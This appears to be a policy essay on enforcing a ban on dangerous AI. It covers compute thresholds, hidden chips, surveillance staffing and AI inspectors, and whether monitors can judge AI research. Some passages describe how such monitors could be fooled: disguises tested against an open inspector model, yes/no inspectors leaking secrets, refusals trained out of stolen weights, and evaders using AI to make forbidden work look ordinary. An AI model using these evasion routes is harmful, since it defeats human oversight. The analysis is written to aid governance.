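Other work shows the same uncertainty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models directly and finds rates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, but calls the method quite unreliable. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates close to 3 agree by coincidence, since they measure different things.

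For a ban, the most important distinction is between matching an existing model and building one with new abilities. Scher measured how quickly others can cheaply match what existing models do. Distillation helps a lot with this, but as Ho points out, it can't produce abilities that no model has yet reached. The highest estimates are therefore a poor guide to how soon a small group could build the first dangerous model, but a better guide to how soon it could copy one.

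### A worked example

Suppose that:

- a dangerous run needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with today's methods
- an H100 performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed
- the group is willing to let the run go on for a year
- chips do not improve.

Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could own undeclared under the draft agreement, then deliver

16 × (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × (3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds) ≈ 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a year

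which is too little by a factor of 500. Algorithmic progress closes that gap after

years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly rate of progress)

or about 5.7 years at 3 times a year, 2.7 years at 10 and 1.5 years at 60. A home graphics card that performs 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second delivers about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP a year. Its gap is about 32,000, which takes 9.4, 4.5 or 2.5 years to close.

The same arithmetic gives a rough number of places to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten guessed that about a million AI chips would remain unaccounted for even after more tracing. If all of them were H100s, and their owners split them into clusters just large enough for the run, the numbers would be:

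| Hardware that can do the run in a year | At 3× a year | At 10× | At 60× | Most hidden sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 H100s | Now | Now | Now | 125 |
| 800 H100s | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months | 1,250 |
| 16 H100s | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years | 62,500 |
| 1 H100 | 8.2 years | 3.9 years | 2.2 years | 1 million |
| 1 home graphics card | 9.4 years | 4.5 years | 2.5 years | Any home with a card |

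A state could investigate 125 suspected sites with existing police and intelligence agencies, but it would struggle with 62,500.

The first assumption is the weakest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably already passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so a dangerous run may well need more. If it needs 100 times more, every date is 4.2 years later at the slowest rate and 13 months later at the fastest. Chip speed matters less. Using the draft agreement's figure of 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second makes the dates ten months earlier at the slowest rate and less than three months earlier at the fastest. A home card also has far too little memory to train today's largest models, so the last row assumes that better methods make dangerous models much smaller as well as reducing the computation needed to train them.

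The regime could lower its limit as methods improve, but this gains little time. Cutting the limit from sixteen chips to eight delays the date by about eight months if methods become 3 times as efficient each year, and by about two months if they become 60 times as efficient. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post introducing Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run too small to police. *Chinese room AI to survive the inescapable end of compute governance* offers a gut feeling that limits on compute would stop working in 10 to 20 years, later than any date in the table.

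### What a research ban changes

All those dates assume that research carries on at its present speed. If a ban stopped it completely, the gap would stay at 500 for ever. If a ban only slowed it, so that a year's progress took two years or ten, sixteen H100s would become enough after:

| Speed of research | From 3× a year | From 10× | From 60× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
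| Half | 11 years | 5.4 years | 3 years |
| One tenth | 57 years | 27 years | 15 years |

To keep sixteen chips safe for 20 years, a research ban would have to remove about 72% of progress if the present rate is a factor of 3 a year, and 92% if it is a factor of 60. The remaining progress compounds, so a ban that lets some research continue could be good enough for ten years but useless over fifty.

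Chip limits would themselves slow some algorithmic research, because researchers need chips for experiments, but how much is disputed. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) traces 36 improvements used in two leading open models back to the papers that introduced them. About half would have been possible on eight H100s. The transformer took roughly 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to develop, which sixteen H100s could do in under two hours. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow progress dramatically.

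But he counted only published experiments, so he missed failed ones and much of the later full-scale testing. The compute used in such research has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continues, he expects a typical improvement in 2028 to take 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and limits on chips would then restrict this research more. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article published by Epoch AI, reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

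There is also evidence that small clusters gain less from new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that pay off mainly in large training runs. These were the move from an older design, the LSTM, to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, applies this to the draft agreement. Forethought calculates that the compute needed for a given result halved about every 7 months while companies were scaling up, but would have halved only every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. It infers that a cap on training is more effective, and a research ban less necessary, than Scher and colleagues supposed. At the slower rate, closing the 500-fold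 gap would take 9.7 years.

That figure could be too high or too low. Almost all of it comes from the switch to transformers, and without another idea as good, progress would be far slower. But the underlying experiments used at most 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and sixteen H100s could do 200,000 times as much in a year. The calculation also leaves out the later stages of training, which have produced much of the recent improvement.

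A regime that capped training would probably face a rate near or below the bottom of Barnett's range, if nobody had yet trained a dangerous model. At that rate, sixteen chips would be enough in perhaps six to ten years, or later if the research ban worked. The Forethought article also raises a problem for Plan A, which would keep increasing the size of training runs while trying to slow research. Larger runs make good ideas easier to notice, so it would be hard to keep researchers from finding them.

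Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. He expects compliance to be hard to verify, since researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of secret research programmes too. Like Scher, he expects the restrictions to achieve much less once AI can do the research.

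### Undeclared chips

Someone with 8,000 H100s that no government knows about could carry out the run in the table's first row. Barnett gives three ways chips could stay hidden: smugglers move them without records, states that expect a ban stockpile them beforehand, and armed forces keep theirs out of any register. He cites a March 2026 case in which a technology company's co-founder faced charges of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, that sum would buy about 80,000 of them, enough for ten simultaneous year-long runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

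Most of the world's AI computing power still sits in a few large data centres. But Barnett points out that the number of chips governments can't see matters more than the share they can, and that number is growing as more countries buy chips. He rates this growth "difficult" to reverse. A determined government could later find some hidden facilities, but not chips scattered among thousands of small owners. To slow the spread, he suggests that states limit sales to small buyers and have them rent computing power from large data centres instead.

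### Training spread over many sites

A group could also reach 8,000 chips by linking 500 legal clusters of sixteen chips each over the internet. The clusters would cost about $250 million in total, and the only algorithmic progress the group would need is a way to train over slow connections. Slow connections are a real obstacle, but researchers at leading companies and in small groups keep publishing ways to reduce the traffic between sites.

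According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, decentralized training projects are growing about 20-fold a year and training a leading model this way is technically feasible, but they are unlikely to match the leading companies' compute this decade. Open projects rely on volunteers or paying members, and a secret one would also have to keep hundreds of sites hidden.

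Barnett lists several countermeasures. A regime could limit the memory of unregistered clusters, since each site normally has to hold a large part of the model. It could lower the number of chips people may own without registering, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leave the problem to intelligence agencies. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) also concludes that rules must be designed specifically to catch this kind of evasion. All of Barnett's measures except the memory limit would require more monitoring, and checking internet traffic would extend it to the connections between sites.

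### New methods and longer inference

A new kind of AI that needed far less compute could suddenly make limits on training useless. Barnett calls this speculative, and there is no rate for it to put into the formula. He treats longer inference, which is already in use, as a milder version of the same problem. If long inference makes a model dangerous, a limit on training doesn't cover the step that creates the danger. But if that inference takes a great deal of computing, only large data centres could run it, and inspectors would already be there.

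The modification of existing models is a more immediate problem. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. For a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, that is at most 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone who starts with the weights therefore faces a gap of a factor of 5 instead of 500. If that gap shrinks by a factor of 3 each year, sixteen H100s would close it in about 18 months. This is why Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if somebody could modify it to cause a catastrophe, or to help build an AI that would.

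### Models that already exist

Once such a model exists, inspectors have to watch every machine that could run it. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a single cluster of a few chips to run. If a dangerous model could run on sixteen H100s, the table's third row would apply immediately, whatever the rate of algorithmic progress.

Deleting the model would not solve this. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages, and the developer could have kept another copy on an ordinary disk. Even an honest government that destroyed every copy would have no way to prove it to a rival. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. At a minimum, he would have inspectors monitor the developer's inference from then on and watch for attempts to take the weights out. However, somebody might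 have taken them before the inspectors arrived.

Publication is worse still, because anyone can then download the weights and nobody can recall them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a model with private weights first matched the best downloadable model. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and was 93 days behind. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases in the comparison were between 71 and 130 days behind when they came out.

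Other measures give a somewhat longer delay. Epoch AI finds an average delay of 4 months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they haven't released, in which case downloadable models are further behind the best existing ones.

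Even ten months is sooner than most of the dates in the worked example. If a company released a dangerous closed model and its competitors carried on as they do now, anyone could probably download an equally capable one within a year. At 3 times a year, algorithmic progress would take more than five years to put the same ability on sixteen chips. To avoid watching small clusters, a regime therefore has to stop the first dangerous model, or at least stop anyone from publishing a comparable one. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

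## How much of the watching people can do without AI

A regime with too much to watch can start by hiring more people. Whether it can hire enough depends on whether it needs to watch published research, known researchers or everybody.

### Reading the papers

Researchers in computer science, physics and mathematics post much of their new work on arXiv, a website for papers that haven't yet been peer reviewed. It received a record 42,152 papers in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). At half an hour each, reading them all would take about 21,000 hours a month, or about 130 people working 160 hours each. Most have nothing to do with AI, but someone should probably still glance at them, because a method useful for AI can come from statistics or physics.

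Half an hour is enough to see what a paper is about but often not enough to judge whether it matters. Giving every paper a full working day would take about 2,100 readers, all able to follow technical research. The regime would need far fewer people if the 130 readers passed only the most relevant 5% to experts, since about 105 experts could read those at a day per paper.

The amount of reading is growing quickly, though. Monthly submissions to arXiv took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then almost doubled again in two years. Boboris (2026) says in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog, that AI tools are contributing to the increase. If submissions kept doubling every two years, the number of readers would have to grow from 130 to about 4,200 within ten years. In September 2026 alone, the papers generated almost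 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators, and in October the site limited how many papers each person can submit. A regime could also set such limits, and a ban on AI research would presumably reduce the number of papers on AI.

A ban would also drive the most important work into secrecy. People who know their research is illegal are unlikely to post it publicly, so reading papers would mainly catch researchers who publish an idea without realising it is dangerous.

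### Interviewing the researchers

To find secret work, officials would have to talk to the people able to do it. If they interviewed 10,000 researchers four times a year, and each interview took two person-days including preparation, they would need 80,000 person-days a year, or about 360 interviewers working 220 days each.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year, while most of its other methods need years of development. Interviewers can also check promises too vague for any instrument to measure, such as a laboratory's promise to follow its own safety rules. The paper suggests holding interviews in neutral places, with guarantees of privacy and safety.

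The number of interviewers needed depends on how many people could make the next important discovery. Interviewing all 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would take about 2,500 interviewers. Interviewing 10 million people with basic technical knowledge of AI would take about 360,000, which is more than the number of police officers in most countries. Interviews would also miss researchers who lie well, however many interviewers there were.

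People can therefore monitor papers and a few thousand known researchers with almost no help from AI, although they may not do it well enough.

### Watching everyone

If cheaper methods eventually allowed people to build dangerous AI at home, the regime might have to watch everybody. Watching 8 billion people for 16 waking hours a day would take 16 billion watchers, twice the world's population, each working an eight-hour shift every day. Watching each person for a random 1% of those hours, or about ten minutes a day, would still take 160 million watchers.

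The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, shows how far a state has gone in using people to watch its population. At its height it had about 91,000 employees, and near the end about 189,000 informants, in a country of some 16 million people. At the same ratios to population, a world police force would have about 45 million employees and more than 90 million informants.

Even the Stasi couldn't watch everyone all the time, so it relied on informants to report on people they already knew, such as colleagues and neighbours. Informants are better at detecting political opinions, which people share with each other, than a program running on a computer in a spare room. An informant inside an AI laboratory would be much more useful, but would have to be there already when the illegal project began.

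### Bostrom's freedom tags

Since people can't watch everyone, they would need machines to flag what is worth their attention. The "freedom tag" that Matthew Barnett warned about comes from a thought experiment in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper about technologies that could devastate civilisation. The paper's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery.

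In the thought experiment, AI does only the first round of sorting, using hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. Human "freedom officers" review what it flags and can ask the wearer to explain or provide a better view before deciding whether to send the police. Wearers who ignore repeated warnings may face arrest.

People can take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

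Bostrom calculates that if the technology's price fell to, for example, about $140 per person per year, watching the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system could save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. He gives no estimate of how many officers the stations would need.

### The cost of false alarms

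The number of officers needed depends mainly on how often the AI flags innocent people. If it wrongly flags 0.01% of people each day, there would be 800,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 17,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. The table also shows higher rates. All its figures are based on the assumption that 10,000 people are doing forbidden work on any given day and that the AI flags 9,000 of them.

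| False alarms per person per day | False alarms a day | Officers on duty | Average time between false alarms for one person | False alarms per real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 17,000 | 27 years | 89 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 170,000 | 2.7 years | 890 |
| 1% | 80 million | 1.7 million | 100 days | 8,900 |

Even 1.7 million officers would be affordable. At $50,000 each, they would cost $85 billion a year, about 8% of Bostrom's $1.1 trillion, and a police force on the Stasi's scale would be far larger. The more serious problem is that the police would question or examine 80 million innocent people every day. An officer who reviewed 48 alarms a day would also see a real case only about once every 185 working days, and might easily dismiss it as another false alarm.

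A false alarm rate of 0.01% is much harder to achieve than it sounds, because the AI judges each person many times a day. If it makes a separate judgement every minute for 16 hours, it makes 960 a day for each person. To wrongly flag only one person in 10,000 a day, it can make about one mistake in 10 million judgements. For comparison, the power-meter method of Kimpson and colleagues had a false alarm rate of 1%, although it monitored buildings rather than people.

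Bostrom suggests that the public could do some of the reviewing. The system would send each suspicious video, with identities hidden, to 100 random citizens, and pass it to the authorities if at least ten of them thought it needed investigating. With 800,000 false alarms a day, each person in the world would have to watch one video every 100 days, and with 80 million, one every day.

He also mentions a smaller version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. With 100,000 people on the list, even a 1% false alarm rate would produce only 1,000 alarms a day, which about 21 officers could handle. If the list had only 10,000 researchers, 20,000 people working eight-hour shifts could watch them without any AI. That would be oppressive and expensive, but states have employed larger secret police forces. Both approaches would miss anyone who isn't on the list.

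### What the tags would miss

Bostrom doesn't recommend the system. He takes no position in the paper on whether more surveillance would be good overall, and he says it is an open question whether the world is as vulnerable as he describes. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views. People who knew they were always being recorded might become more guarded and conventional. He gave the "freedom tag" an Orwellian name as a reminder of how governments might use it.

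Two of his other caveats matter more for a ban on superintelligence. Watching citizens does little to stop a government that wants the forbidden technology itself, and he gives a race to build superintelligence as an example of this danger. He thinks such cases require strong global governance.

He also says that surveillance works only if the forbidden activity looks different from activities people want to allow. Someone assembling a bomb handles unusual materials, but someone doing illegal AI research may just be typing. To tell this person from an ordinary programmer, the AI would have to read the screen and understand the code. Watching everyone therefore requires AI, and that AI may have to be fairly capable to be accurate.

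Public support might also be lacking. Bostrom expects that if easy nuclear weapons had already destroyed a few cities, people would accept jailing a hundred innocents for every real plotter. He thinks the will to take strong measures may never appear without such clear evidence. Superintelligence might give no comparable warning before it was too late.

### Sorting without intelligence

Some sorting needs very little AI. The IAEA's 1,400 cameras mostly take still pictures at intervals, and the agency's software can pick out the ones in which something has changed. If each camera took one picture every ten minutes, there would be about 200,000 a day. Even without the software, seven people on eight-hour shifts could look at them all, at one second each. Watching continuous video from the same cameras would take about 4,200 people.

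This works because very little should move in a store of spent nuclear fuel. Data centres are similar, since nobody should remove a rack of chips without telling the inspectors. A program that compares two pictures can detect a missing rack without being able to recognise chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using more capable AI to search video from data centres, partly to add to the available labour, but simple software could do much of this.

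Cameras show whether the chips are still there, but they can't show what the chips are doing.

### An inspector that can keep a secret

A facility's owner may be unwilling to let foreign inspectors examine its code and commands, because people remember what they see and can take it home. Hiring more inspectors would increase that danger. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest using AI inspectors instead, which would examine the code and commands and report only whether the facility was creating dangerous new models. They call this "speculative but increasingly plausible", and think it could also help in the distant future, when AI development may need less computing power and be spread over more sites.

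*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar idea, an "Evaluations Bot" that two rival states would build together. Testing a model properly can require retraining it and running repeated experiments with direct access to its weights, which few states would allow a rival's scientists to do. The bot would do this work and reveal only the result.

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, set out what it would take to trust an AI in this role, although they were thinking of businesses and individuals rather than treaties. They give three conditions:

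- The model keeps no memory of anything it sees.
- Fixed rules, which all parties can check, control what goes into the model and what comes out.
- The model is capable enough for the task and does what the parties expect.

One of their examples is a regulator who wants to know whether a company is storing private data insecurely. The two agree on a model and a question. The model then reads the company's code, and the system allows it to answer only YES or NO. For very high security, they imagine building the model into its own hardware, X-raying that hardware to compare it with the blueprints, and putting it in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Switching the power off would erase its memory.

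In January 2025 they thought all three conditions were "only partially achievable". They also tested Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash on a puzzle that involves checking whether any two connected points have the same colour. It answered correctly only 35% of the time, though it wrote a correct program to do the checking more often than that. The result is weak evidence about 2026 models, which are far more capable, and inspectors could use ordinary software for such exact checks anyway.

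Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, have since built a working prototype. It runs a language model inside a protected part of a computer that the computer's owner can't read. The protected part can also prove to outsiders what program it is running. They trained the model not to repeat secrets, and added a monitor that rewrites any answer that still would. The prototype could answer questions about a private document, find what several private lists had in common and search a private database, while revealing very little private information. A treaty inspector's job would resemble answering questions about a private document, with computer code as the document.

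### Why rival states might not trust it

The prototype requires everyone to trust the company that made the chips, such as Intel or Nvidia. China would have good reason not to trust an American company with its military secrets. Duddu and He also leave out attacks that infer secrets from physical traces. Shumailov and colleagues expect their own design to be vulnerable to these attacks, for example through timing or power use. A state that had the inspector's computer on its territory could easily take such measurements, and Gargiulo and Kulp have shown how much a chip's power use can reveal.

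Making the inspector easy to check conflicts with keeping it hard to fool. According to Shumailov and colleagues, proving exactly which model is running requires, in practice, an open model, whose weights everyone can see. But they warn that an open model lets attackers use their own computers to prepare inputs that fool it. A state that wanted to hide a training run could try thousands of disguises on its own copy of the inspector and use one that worked.

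Even an inspector that only answers YES or NO can leak secrets if it answers enough questions. The answers to twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility from about a million. The states could prevent this by fixing the questions in advance, but then the inspector couldn't follow up on something odd as a person would.

People also have to follow up a verdict of YES. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses a simpler version, in which one country writes a filter that another must run on everything going into and out of its AI models. The filter reports only whether each use is permitted. It could miss most violations and still be effective, because a serious project would use the models many times. If it caught only 1% of forbidden uses, and its errors were independent, a project with 500 such uses would have less than a 1% chance of going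 undetected. But people would still have to check what it flagged. The paper describes this step as critical and suggests using an international committee cut off from outside networks. With a billion uses a day and a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the committee would need about 2,100 people at ten minutes per case, and they would see some of the secrets that the filter was supposed to protect.

People could do the inspecting instead of AI. For one method that requires inspectors to read a rival's code, the same paper suggests making them live at the site and restricting their contact with home for a time. According to the paper, the secrets they learn may be out of date within months or a couple of years when AI is advancing quickly. Under a successful ban, however, AI would advance slowly, and the secrets would stay valuable for longer. Inspectors might then be cut off from home for ten years,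 and few people would take such a job.

So secrecy is a reason to want AI even where there are enough people. But states could do without AI by accepting some leaks or switching off any chips they won't let inspectors examine. An AI inspector would also need to be more capable than a camera program, and the paper warns that a model capable enough for some of this work might not be trustworthy.

### When evaders have AI

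Everything so far assumes that the people under surveillance have little help from AI. With more help, they could give officials much more to read. If someone used AI to post a million decoy papers a month, the regime would need about 3,100 more readers just to spend half an hour on each. The regime could limit submissions or require proof of identity, but arXiv set its October record after introducing its own limit.

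AI could also reduce the number of people who know about a secret project. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 100 members, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. If AI does most of the work and the project needs only five people, the chance falls to 5%. Interviews would also become less useful, because officials would have fewer people to question and the project's leaders could more easily choose members for their loyalty.

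*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping logs of any AI that works on algorithms or chip design, so that a trusted inspector can check them. But a person who reads 250 words a minute can read about 120,000 in a working day. If each AI wrote ten times that much a day, reading its logs would take ten people, and reading the logs of the 100,000 expert-level AIs that a major state operation might use would take a million. Logs also cover only the AI systems that the regime knows about.

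The paper also proposes that countries train their models to refuse to help anyone break the agreement. That would make it harder to misuse permitted AI services, but someone with a copy of a model's weights could retrain it to stop refusing.

Better disguises may do the most to raise the minimum capability that monitors need. If evaders use AI to make forbidden work look ordinary, the regime can keep catching it by flagging more borderline cases, but that means more false alarms. Raising the false-alarm rate from 0.01% to 1% would require 100 times as many officers, who would still have to recognise disguises that had almost fooled the monitoring AI. The regime could instead use a monitor with better judgement. It might not have to be as capable as the evaders' AI, since spotting a disguise can be easier than inventing one, but it would have to improve as their AI did.

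## Whether an AI can recognise dangerous AI research without being able to do it

Some of the monitors enforcing a ban will eventually have to judge research itself, and an AI that understands research well enough to judge it may also be able to do it. The minimum capability needed for this part of the job could therefore be close to the level at which a monitor becomes dangerous, or above it.

A monitor might not need to be able to do AI research if it only has to tell whether somebody is trying to make AI more capable, just as a customs officer can recognise gun parts without being able to design a gun. But if it has to predict whether an idea would work, it would be doing a large part of an AI researcher's job.

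### Reasons to think recognition is easier

Christiano pointed out that checking work is often easier than producing it. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 8,051 is 83 × 97, but finding those two factors takes some searching. A monitor would have a similar advantage if it could read a project's code and results, because the researchers would already have done the hard part.

A monitor may not have to understand a research idea to recognise that someone is trying to build a more capable AI. People who want to improve an AI need to find out whether it has improved, so they train several versions, give them all the same tests and keep the best. A monitor with access to a project's logs could look for this pattern without knowing why one version did better. Developers of permitted medical AI also compare versions this way, but the choice of tests could help the monitor tell the projects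 apart. Medical developers mostly use medical tests, while someone building a more capable general model has to test general abilities.

The approved list in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues makes the job even easier for medium-sized training runs, because a monitor can reject any method that isn't on it. Peter Barnett mentions a similar option for a world where dangerous models already exist. Inspectors could verify that chips run only approved models, rather than try to detect forbidden uses such as AI research. Ordinary software can do part of this verification by comparing the digital fingerprints of files.

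A monitor also does not need to run experiments, so the regime could deny it chips and programming tools. Even a monitor that knew a lot about AI would then have no way to test its ideas.

### Why the ability may carry over

Yudkowsky's argument about red and blue cars applies less directly here, because recognising an idea and having one are different tasks. But a monitor that can't produce good ideas can still help someone find them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak AI writes 1,000 research proposals, only one of which would work, and its owner might have to test them all to find it. A stolen monitor that picks out 90% of good ideas and wrongly picks 1% of bad ones would select about 11 proposals. The owner would then need about 12 experiments per success instead of 1,000, making the owner's chips about 80 times as productive.

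The monitor would help the thief only if it could tell good ideas from bad ones. A monitor that flags every attempt to improve AI would flag all 1,000 proposals, which wouldn't help the thief choose among them. A regime should therefore prefer monitors that judge what a proposal aims to do rather than whether it would work.

Aims are hard to judge when researchers hide them or don't realise what they have found. An important discovery can also look trivial. Each unit in a neural network passes its input through a simple function, and for decades the usual choice was an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. Networks with many layers learn much better with the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Writing it takes one short line of code. To see why it matters, a reader has to know that training sends a correction signal backwards through the layers, and that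 each sigmoid passes on at most a quarter of that signal, while an active ReLU passes on all of it. Ignoring the effect of the weights, at most about a millionth of the signal is left after ten sigmoid layers (0.25<sup>10</sup>).

A monitor could discover the value of such a change by understanding this reasoning, which takes a researcher's knowledge, or by trying the change on a chip, which is an experiment. Checking a multiplication takes almost no work, but the only reliable way to check a new AI method is often to train a model.

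### What TasteVal measured

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well current models judge experiments. It defines research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and it tests the last two. The AI under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A second AI, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports what happened. The Coder is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison.

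The test has eight new, open-ended tasks on subjects such as choosing training data and training language models. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task. The experts worked with the same Coder and limits but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the standard.

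They then compared how much computing people and models needed to reach the same score. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost an average of $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

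These results undermine the idea that a monitor is harmless without a laboratory. The Researcher outdid the experts without running any experiments itself, because the Coder ran them. Anyone who stole a monitor with the same skill could pair it with an ordinary coding model. The hardware would also be easy to get. At the draft agreement's figure of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a 40-hour attempt on one H100 would use about 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, about a seventieth of what anyone could use without permission. An undeclared cluster of sixteen H100s could complete about 3,500 such attempts in a year. The agreement's chip limits would not prevent this work, although its research ban would forbid it.

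On the other hand, TasteVal is far from a test of whether a model could create superintelligence. Its tasks run on a single chip and have clear, quick scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tried became roughly half as efficient, though four tasks are too few to be sure. The quality of models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

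The models also succeeded without inventing much. Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI search the literature and sort 540 of the models' submissions by novelty. None contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the human submissions, 72% of which combined known parts in a new way. TasteVal therefore doesn't show that a model could discover something as important as the transformer. But it does expose a weakness in lists of approved methods, because a monitor that checks each component separately will approve a powerful new combination of familiar parts. To prevent this, the list would have to specify complete recipes, and the regime would have to reject every new combination, however harmless.

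### Judging an idea before anyone has tried it

A monitor will often have to judge a proposal before it has results. Jaffe and Sherburn tested something similar by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. The best models had closed about half the gap between a perfect forecaster's error and the error from always guessing that the score wouldn't change. On the current trend, models would not close 90% of the gap until about 2030.

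So the models that beat experts by trial and error are still fairly poor at predicting how an experiment will turn out. A regime would want a monitor that predicts results well but is poor at doing the research. However, a monitor wouldn't usually need to predict an exact score, only roughly whether a method was promising, which is probably easier.

This kind of foresight would also help someone doing the research. As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, a researcher who can predict an experiment's result can skip it and use the computing power for experiments whose results are less certain. Training a monitor to judge untested ideas better would therefore tend to make it a better researcher.

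*IdeaTaste* (2026) is more encouraging. It compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the research that human communities chose to do. The agents fell well short of people, even in groups up to 17 times larger, but they were better at finding the directions people were working on than at turning a direction into a concrete approach. That mix of abilities could perhaps be enough for a monitor that only had to notice which directions secret researchers might take. The comparison may underrate the agents as researchers, since an idea that no human group pursued could still be good.

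Jaffe and Sherburn also used AI to check their own test for cheating, such as training on data meant only for checking results. An auditor built on Opus 5.5 read the logs of every run, and the researchers checked each accusation by hand, which removes false alarms but can't reveal cheating that the auditor missed. This is roughly the job of a monitor with a clear list of rules. A weaker model might be able to do it, but the auditor in this test used the same model that had performed best as a researcher.

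A regime that built its research monitor from Opus 5.5 would likewise have to guard an AI better than human experts at choosing small experiments. Nobody has yet shown how much weaker a model could be and still recognise disguised research.

### How much AI now speeds up AI research

A monitor that can only help with AI research is still below the danger level. How much current models help gives some idea of how far below that level they are, but AI companies have reported very different amounts of help.

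In its safety report on *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its research. AI was automating parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

Less than two months later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. In that sense, both statements could be true, because AI can do a lot of the work without changing the overall pace if, for example, researchers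 still have to wait for chips. The pace may also have changed since the report, or Kavukcuoglu may have described progress more boldly in an interview than the safety team did in its formal assessment.

The evidence from Anthropic points to a larger effect. Staff from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, worked there between August and October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate from test scores was 1.9 times, but fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

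Outsiders can't fully check this. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

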